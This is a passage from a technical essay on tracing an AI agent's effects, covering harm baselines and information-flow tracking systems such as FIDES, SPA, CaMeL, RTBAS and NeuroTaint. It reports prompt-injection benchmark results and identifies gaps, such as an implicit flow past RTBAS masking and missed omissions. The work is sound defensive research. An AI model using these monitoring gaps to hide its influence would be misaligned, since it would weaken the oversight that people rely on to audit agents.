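The choice of baseline can also decide whether a run looks harmful or beneficial. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure harm by comparison with a default action or policy. They suggest a placebo as the default when judging a medicine, and standard clinical practice when judging a doctor's negligence. When there is no uncertainty, their measure becomes

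$$\text{harm} = \max\big(0,\ U_{\text{default}} - U_{\text{actual}}\big)$$

where *U* is how much the person affected values the result. Benefit is the same with the two terms reversed.

Suppose the company values a working site at 10 and having version 8 at 2, so the actual run is worth 2. Compared with a run in which the agent does nothing, which is worth 0, the agent did no harm and produced a benefit of 2. Compared with a run in which it only renews the certificate, which is worth 10, it did 8 units of harm.

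Checking every available action gives the same five variables as comparing the run with expected conduct, but only because of the answers in this example. Expected conduct differs from the actual run in all three answers, so that one comparison is enough to find every variable the agent could have changed.

### A hundred jobs that always write the same thing

We can separate the rules further by changing the example in two ways, one at a time. In the first, the system also runs 100 jobs that check whether the site is up. In the second, the agent can also renew 1,000 certificates that belong to other teams.

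| Rule | Original (7 variables) | With 100 jobs (107 variables) | With 1,000 other certificates (2,007 variables) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit flow | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Executed branches | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| All branches | 6 | 106 | 2,006 |
| Doing nothing | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Expected conduct | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Some available action | 5 | 5 | 2,005 |

Each of the 100 jobs has its own variable and writes "done" to it whether the site is up or down, so the agent can't affect any of these variables. But the all-branches rule has already labelled `site`, so it also labels all 100. The only variable without a label is `backup`.

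The executed-branches count stays at 4 only because the agent didn't renew the certificate. If it had, the rule would have labelled `cert`, then `site`, then the variables of all 100 jobs, and the count would have been 106. Someone comparing the two lists might think that renewing one certificate had affected 100 jobs, when it had only brought the site back up.

Few real programs are likely to be this extreme. In the JavaScript programs that Staicu and colleagues studied, the share of assignments that stored labelled values peaked at 20% on average, even with hidden flows included. They attribute this fairly low figure to their choice of sources and sinks, which targeted known security problems. If a company labels everything an agent produces and many of its scripts check the agent's answers, the share could be much higher.

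### A thousand other certificates

Now suppose there are no jobs, but 1,000 other teams have lapsed certificates, and each team's site is down as a result. The agent has permission to renew any of the certificates, but nobody has asked it to, and it renews none. This adds 2,000 variables.

For each of these certificates, the agent could have given an answer that made the certificate valid and brought the site back up. The list for "some available action" therefore grows from 5 to 2,005. This list covers what was in the agent's power, which is now much more even though the agent did the same things as before. The all-branches list grows for the same reason, and is one entry longer than this one because it still includes the banner.

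A stricter test would remove some of the new entries. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) holds an agent responsible for an outcome only if the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever anyone else did. In its traffic collision example, a lorry driver isn't responsible because, if the other driver braked, the vehicles would collide whatever he did. Suppose each of the 1,000 teams can switch off its own site. Renewing a team's certificate then doesn't guarantee that its site will be up, so the 1,000 sites come off the list. The 1,000 certificates remain, and the count is still 1,005.

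Expected conduct keeps the count at 5 because the company expected the agent to renew only its own certificate. Similarly, the causal model in *AUDITA* has a variable for a missing action only if a duty required that action, so it would include one missing renewal here, not 1,001.

It also seems reasonable to say that the agent only failed to help the other teams and didn't harm them. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) draws this distinction by choosing a default for how well off someone should be. A customer who doesn't tip leaves the waiter worse off than a tip would have, but doesn't harm him in a country where nobody expects tips. The paper accepts that reasonable people can disagree about the default.

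The other teams might disagree with the company's default too, especially if they thought the agent was looking after their certificates. If the company's policy had given the agent all 1,001 certificates to renew, the same run would have 2,005 effects under expected conduct as well.

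## Language-model agents: when the branch cannot be read

All six rules were applied to the same ten lines of code, which start after the agent has given its answers. Nobody has comparable lines for the model that produced those answers.

Suppose the company uses two agents to handle complaints. A triage agent reads each complaint and writes a note about it. A support agent reads the complaint, the note and the customer's history, and decides whether to issue a refund. If the support agent were a script, it might contain the line `if note = "urgent" then issue_refund(order)`, and the program-counter label would put the triage agent's label on the refund. But a language model has no such line. It produces a tool call from all the text in its context, and any word of that text may have influenced the choice. As *Ghost in the Agent* points out, the branching happens within the model's weights,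 so a log doesn't show it.

A tracker that follows only explicit flows would not connect the refund to the triage agent, because the call contains only an order number and an amount, and neither came from the note.

### Labelling everything that follows

The safe rule is to give each of the model's outputs the labels of everything the model has read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which presents the FIDES system, describes a basic agent that works this way. Whenever a message enters the conversation, the tracker updates the label of the context:

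$$\text{label}(context) := \text{label}(context) \oplus \text{label}(message)$$

Every later tool call and each of its arguments get the context's label. The paper calls this rule sound but possibly too conservative. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, it is the only assumption we can currently make, because how labels should pass through a language model is still an open problem.

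Under this rule, one note is enough to cause label creep. Once the support agent has read it, every call the agent makes in that conversation has the triage agent's label, including refunds for complaints that the triage agent never saw. If the support agent has a permanent memory, the label can carry over into later conversations.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, studied how much of this label creep a designer can avoid by arranging agents differently. They used a simulator that contains no language model. Each simulated task is a random set of tool calls, some of which need the results of others. The simulator divides the calls among several agents and marks some as sensitive. An agent gets the sensitive label by making a sensitive call or by receiving context from an agent that has the label, and then keeps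 it permanently.

The arrangement matters because messages may have to pass through other agents. In a star, every message goes through a central agent. Once that agent has passed on a sensitive result, it has the label, and so does every agent that later receives context from it. In a mesh, every agent is directly connected to every other, so the result reaches only the agent that needs it.

Gregory and colleagues compared a mesh, a star, a ring, a hierarchy and five random networks. They also varied the length of the task, the number of agents, the number of sensitive calls, and whether those calls were spread at random or concentrated in a few agents. They measured the loss of usefulness as

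$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\text{calls that introduce the sensitive label or run under it}}{\text{all calls}}$$

and compared it with the loss in an ideal network that has exactly the direct connections each task needs. To represent the cost of security, they counted the connections that someone would have to monitor.

With five agents, 20 calls and four sensitive calls, the loss was about 5 percentage points above the ideal for the star, 4 for the hierarchy and 3 for the ring, while the mesh matched the ideal. Across the nine networks, the loss fell as the share of possible connections rose, with a rank correlation as strong as −0.96. Using more agents also reduced the loss, because each agent's context kept some labels apart. But the number of connections to monitor in a mesh grows from 10 with five agents to 190 with 20. Concentrating the sensitive calls in a few agents lowered the loss in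 every network.

No arrangement eliminated the loss, and none could by this measure, because the sensitive calls themselves count towards it. If 10 of 20 calls are sensitive, the loss is at least 50% even in the ideal network. Gregory and colleagues conclude that designers also need safe ways to remove labels.

We can apply the simulation to an agent's effects by replacing "sensitive" with "influenced by the triage agent". The loss then becomes the share of calls that the safe rule attributes to the triage agent. The company could lower this share by sending each note only to the agent that needs it. But the simulator counts all exposure as influence, so it can't show how many of the labelled calls the notes affected. Removing the triage agent's label from a refund requires evidence that the note made no difference, while removing a label from a secret requires deciding that its release is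 acceptable.

### Writing the branches down first

*SPA* makes an agent's branches readable by having a planner model write a complete plan for each request before any tool runs. The plan is written in a small language with six kinds of step: retrieving a stored result, calling a tool, asking a second model to interpret some text, showing something to the user, branching and looping. A simple interpreter then follows the plan exactly. The model that interprets text has no tools, and the planner never sees what the tools return, so hostile text in a tool's result can't change the plan.

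A simplified plan for a refund might be:

```
note := read_note(complaint)
verdict := ask_model("Is this urgent?", note)
if verdict.urgent = true then
    receipt := issue_refund(order)
```

We still can't read how the second model produces its verdict, but the verdict is now a named value, and the condition that uses it is written in the plan. SPA gives `verdict` the labels of everything in the second model's input. The program-counter label then passes those labels on to the refund, even though the refund contains none of the note's words.

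SPA is a security system, so it enforces policies on labels as well as recording them. Each label has one part for confidentiality and another for trustworthiness. Before running a plan, SPA checks both parts against the policy of every tool the plan uses, and it rejects the whole plan if any call breaks a policy.

The researchers tested SPA on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, messaging, travel and banking tasks in which tool results may contain hostile instructions. They also split the tasks into series of requests to test what happens when an agent reuses earlier results.

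| Test | Label checks | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Single requests | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Series of requests | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Series of requests | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Few attacks succeeded even without the checks. In the single-request test, four of 949 did, and turning the checks on stopped all four but cut the share of completed tasks almost in half. The program-counter label is probably not the main reason for this drop. The researchers attribute most rejections to plans that pass untrusted tool results to tools that require trusted arguments, and a condition controls a later action in only nine of the 97 tasks. A company that wants a record of the agent's effects could keep the labels and let every plan run, so that no tasks are lost to rejections.

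CaMeL, an earlier system, also has a model write the program before any untrusted data comes in, but as code. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, CaMeL applies a condition's label to a tool call inside the branch, so it would catch the refund. But if a branch just updates a variable, CaMeL raises the variable's label only when that branch runs. The same gap left `publish` without the agent's label in the script for publishing web pages. Turning on CaMeL's policy checks also halves the number of tasks it completes in AgentDojo's banking section.

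*The LLMbda Calculus* presents a programming language for agents with a proof of noninterference for runs that finish. An agent written in it completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without its policy checks, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The language's `fork` command sends the model a question in a temporary copy of the conversation, then discards the copy. The support agent could use a separate copy for each complaint. Each answer would keep the labels of what the model had read, but the labels wouldn't build up in the main conversation.

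Written plans suit work with predictable steps. SPA's planner gets one attempt per request and can't revise the plan after seeing a result, so it would be hard to use for a support agent that needs to investigate an unusual complaint before deciding what to do.

### Passing on only the labels that matter

Other researchers let the model choose its calls freely and try to work out which parts of the context influenced each one. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, pass on only the labels of influential inputs. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes their method as finding the messages that influenced a response, then generating the response again from those messages alone. This second step makes the method safer because the new response can't draw on text the model no longer sees. In more than 85%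 of cases in tests with an agent, the method did better than asking the model to predict the right label.

The search for influential inputs can be slow. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, estimate that even an optimised version needs 16 to 64 extra model calls when there are four to six levels of label. Their own system, RTBAS, uses a screener that examines the whole history in one pass. It divides the history into labelled regions and then works as follows:

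1. The screener marks the regions that seem relevant to the next step.
2. RTBAS joins the labels of those regions into a single label, *l*.
3. It masks every region whose label is not allowed to flow to *l*.
4. The model chooses its next tool calls from the text that remains.
5. RTBAS runs each call if the tool's policy permits *l*, and otherwise asks the user.
6. The result of each call gets *l* as well as any label of its own.

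One version of the screener is a second language model that picks out the relevant regions. The other runs a small open model on the same text and measures how much attention each region receives. A classifier trained on 40 labelled test cases then predicts which regions are relevant, with 81% accuracy on new data. On AgentDojo, RTBAS prevented every targeted attack and completed about 2% fewer tasks under attack.

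Zhong, Chen and colleagues argue that a screener's mistakes can't compromise security, because masked text never reaches the model. More calls get restrictive labels if the screener marks too much, and the model may lack information it needs if the screener marks too little.

But masking appears to leave an implicit flow. The screener reads the whole history, including the regions that RTBAS then masks, so those regions can influence what the model receives. Suppose the triage agent writes "no action needed" in a note and the screener marks the note as irrelevant. RTBAS masks it, and the support agent's next call doesn't get the triage agent's label. If the triage agent had written "urgent", the screener might have kept the note and the support agent might have issued a refund.

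This flow carries at most two bits per step if there are four possible labels, because the masking depends on the screener only through *l*. But one bit is enough to trigger a refund or the release of the 4,000 emails.

*GIF* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no label with a measure of how much each stretch of the input influences the output. It slightly changes the stretch's numerical representation and measures how far the model's distribution of possible outputs shifts. This could help a company rank the influences on a decision. But it may miss a threshold that the small change doesn't cross, just as changing the risk score from 5 to 50 left the request on the automatic route.

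### Would the call still have happened?

*Ghost in the Agent* presents NeuroTaint, a tool that examines an agent's log after the run. It builds a graph connecting each source to the steps that came after it. When the agent saves text to memory, NeuroTaint also saves the text's labels, so it can restore them when the agent retrieves the text days later.

For each call to a sink, NeuroTaint first looks for the source's content in the call's arguments. It checks for a unique marker it added to the source, then for shared wording, then for similar meaning. It also compares the arguments with short passages from the source, because a comparison with a whole web page can miss one relevant sentence. If it finds nothing, it tests for implicit influence by replacing the source with a neutral placeholder, such as "No relevant information found".

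The paper's definition of implicit influence compares the actual run with a run that has the placeholder, and one of the paper's examples describes querying the agent again. But the prompt in the paper is for a language-model judge, which reads both versions of the history and predicts whether the agent would still make the call. The judge also rates its own confidence, and the researchers warn that this rating is not a calibrated probability.

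Asking a judge takes little compute, an average of 457 tokens (short pieces of text) per query, and doesn't require anyone to restore the agent's environment. But the answer is only a prediction of what a rerun would show, and the paper doesn't test these predictions against reruns.

To evaluate NeuroTaint, the researchers built TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, information is supposed to pass from a source to a sink. The other half also contain a source and a sink, but no information is supposed to pass between them. The researchers compared NeuroTaint with a version of FIDES. They ran each scenario five times with a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, as the agent, and counted a flow as detected if a tool reported it in at least three runs.

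| Evidence needed to find the flow | Scenarios | Found by NeuroTaint | Found by FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact marker | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| Shared wording | 45 | 45 | 36 |
| Similar meaning | 85 | 75 | 40 |
| Similarity to a short passage | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Influence on the decision alone | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| All flows | 200 | 187 | 108 |

In the 200 scenarios without a flow, NeuroTaint raised 16 false alarms and FIDES raised 106. Their F1 scores were 0.928 and 0.522.

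NeuroTaint's lead over FIDES probably overstates its advantage over the safe rule. That rule labels every call the agent makes after reading a source, so it should miss few flows within a single conversation. The version of FIDES in the comparison instead looks for known paths between tools, and it missed 23 of the 40 implicit flows. It also reported nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. On two older benchmarks, where the task is to recognise unsafe actions, NeuroTaint and FIDES scored almost the same.

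The table also doesn't show how much the judge contributes. The researchers write that the tool finds substantially fewer implicit flows without the test for implicit influence, and they refer to an ablation, an experiment with that test switched off. But the results they refer to only break down the full tool's performance by type of evidence. NeuroTaint also checks for shared wording in the implicit scenarios, so the judge may not have been responsible for all 37 detections.

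The false alarms are a greater concern for anyone tracing an agent's effects. NeuroTaint reported a flow in all 14 scenarios where the agent's output covered the same topic as the source but didn't draw on it. The triage and support agents write about the same complaints all day, so a similar tool could often report influence where there is only a shared topic.

TaintBench's labels also describe what each scenario was designed to do, not what happened in a particular run. When the researchers used the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, NeuroTaint found 54.7% of the labeled flows, down from 93.5%. They suggest that stronger models often stopped before making the harmful call. Those runs may have contained no flow to find.

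### Calls the agent did not make

A source can also stop an agent from doing something. Suppose the triage agent mistakenly writes "resolved" in a note on a complaint, and the support agent reads the note and doesn't issue a refund. If the note had been blank, the support agent would have issued one.

NeuroTaint can't detect this influence on the refund because it tests for implicit influence only when the log contains a call to a sink, and this log contains no refund call. Its definition has the same limit. It covers calls the agent made that would disappear or have different arguments without the source, but not calls that would appear only if the source were removed.

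RTBAS has a similar gap. It computes the label *l* before the model chooses its tool calls but attaches it only to the results of those calls, so if the model makes no call, there is no result to label. A separate screening step labels the model's reply to the user, but that label doesn't identify the missing refund.

SPA handles omissions better because its plans include the steps that might not run. Before execution, SPA can't determine which branch the interpreter will take, so it applies the condition's label to both. In the refund plan, `receipt` has the note's label even if no refund takes place. Steps after the conditional can't use `receipt`, because names defined inside a branch aren't available outside it. A branch also can't overwrite an earlier variable, which rules out Denning and Denning's two-line program that sets `y` to 1 and then sometimes changes it to 0.

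These restrictions apply only to variables in the plan. If the plan skips the refund, the customer's balance stays the same, and a later step may read that balance with another tool. SPA gives the result the labels of that step's inputs and a standard label for the tool, but not the label of the condition that prevented the refund.

Memory may create another gap. After a run, SPA stores the results for later requests and shows the planner a list that describes them without revealing their contents. The published algorithm doesn't specify what to store for a skipped step. If SPA stores nothing, the next planner will see a list without that step's result, such as a receipt, and could write a different plan. Since SPA treats the list as trusted, the new plan would not carry the label of the condition that caused the skip.

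SPA also can't label a step that the planner never wrote. If the planner leaves refunds out of the plan, there is no skipped branch to analyse, so we again have to ask what the agent was supposed to do.

A company could extend NeuroTaint's test to omissions by starting from the calls it expected. If its policy requires a refund for a damaged order and the log doesn't contain one, the company could replace the triage agent's note and check whether the support agent then issues the refund. A measure like that of *GIF* might also help, because it uses the distribution of possible outputs. If the note reduced the chance of a refund from 90% to 5%, that distribution would change a great deal, even though the support agent's actual output wasn't a refund.

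### From influences on a decision to its effects

Like Sightline, these systems trace what influenced an agent's decision, not what the decision changed. They can still help trace effects when one agent's output is another agent's input. The company could name the triage agent's notes as the source and the support agent's tool calls as the sinks. NeuroTaint could then look for notes that the support agent copied, paraphrased or acted on, including notes it had saved to memory. In TaintBench, NeuroTaint found 28 of the 30 flows that crossed between sessions or agents. Ordinary software carries out the support agent's calls, so the company can trace what follows with program labels and reruns.

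The replacement text determines the baseline. Replacing the triage agent's note with a neutral placeholder shows what the support agent would have done if the triage agent had contributed nothing, so it corresponds to the inaction baseline. To find the effects of a mistaken note, the company should replace it with the note it expected the triage agent to write.

NeuroTaint also replaces only one source at a time. If either the triage agent's note or the customer's email alone would have prompted the refund, it could miss both, just as the simple comparison missed both approvals of a release.

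If the company reruns the support agent instead of asking a judge, it also has to allow for chance, because a language model can respond differently to the same text. Suppose the agent issues refunds half the time, with or without the note. After a run with a refund, a single rerun without the note would have a 50% chance of producing no refund, which would wrongly suggest that the note had made the difference.

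Repeated runs give better evidence. Suppose the support agent issues a refund in 18 of 20 runs with the note and in 3 of 20 without it. If these rates are accurate, at most 3 of every 18 refunds issued with the note would have happened without it. The chance that an actual refund under the same conditions depended on the note is therefore at least 15/18, or about 83%.
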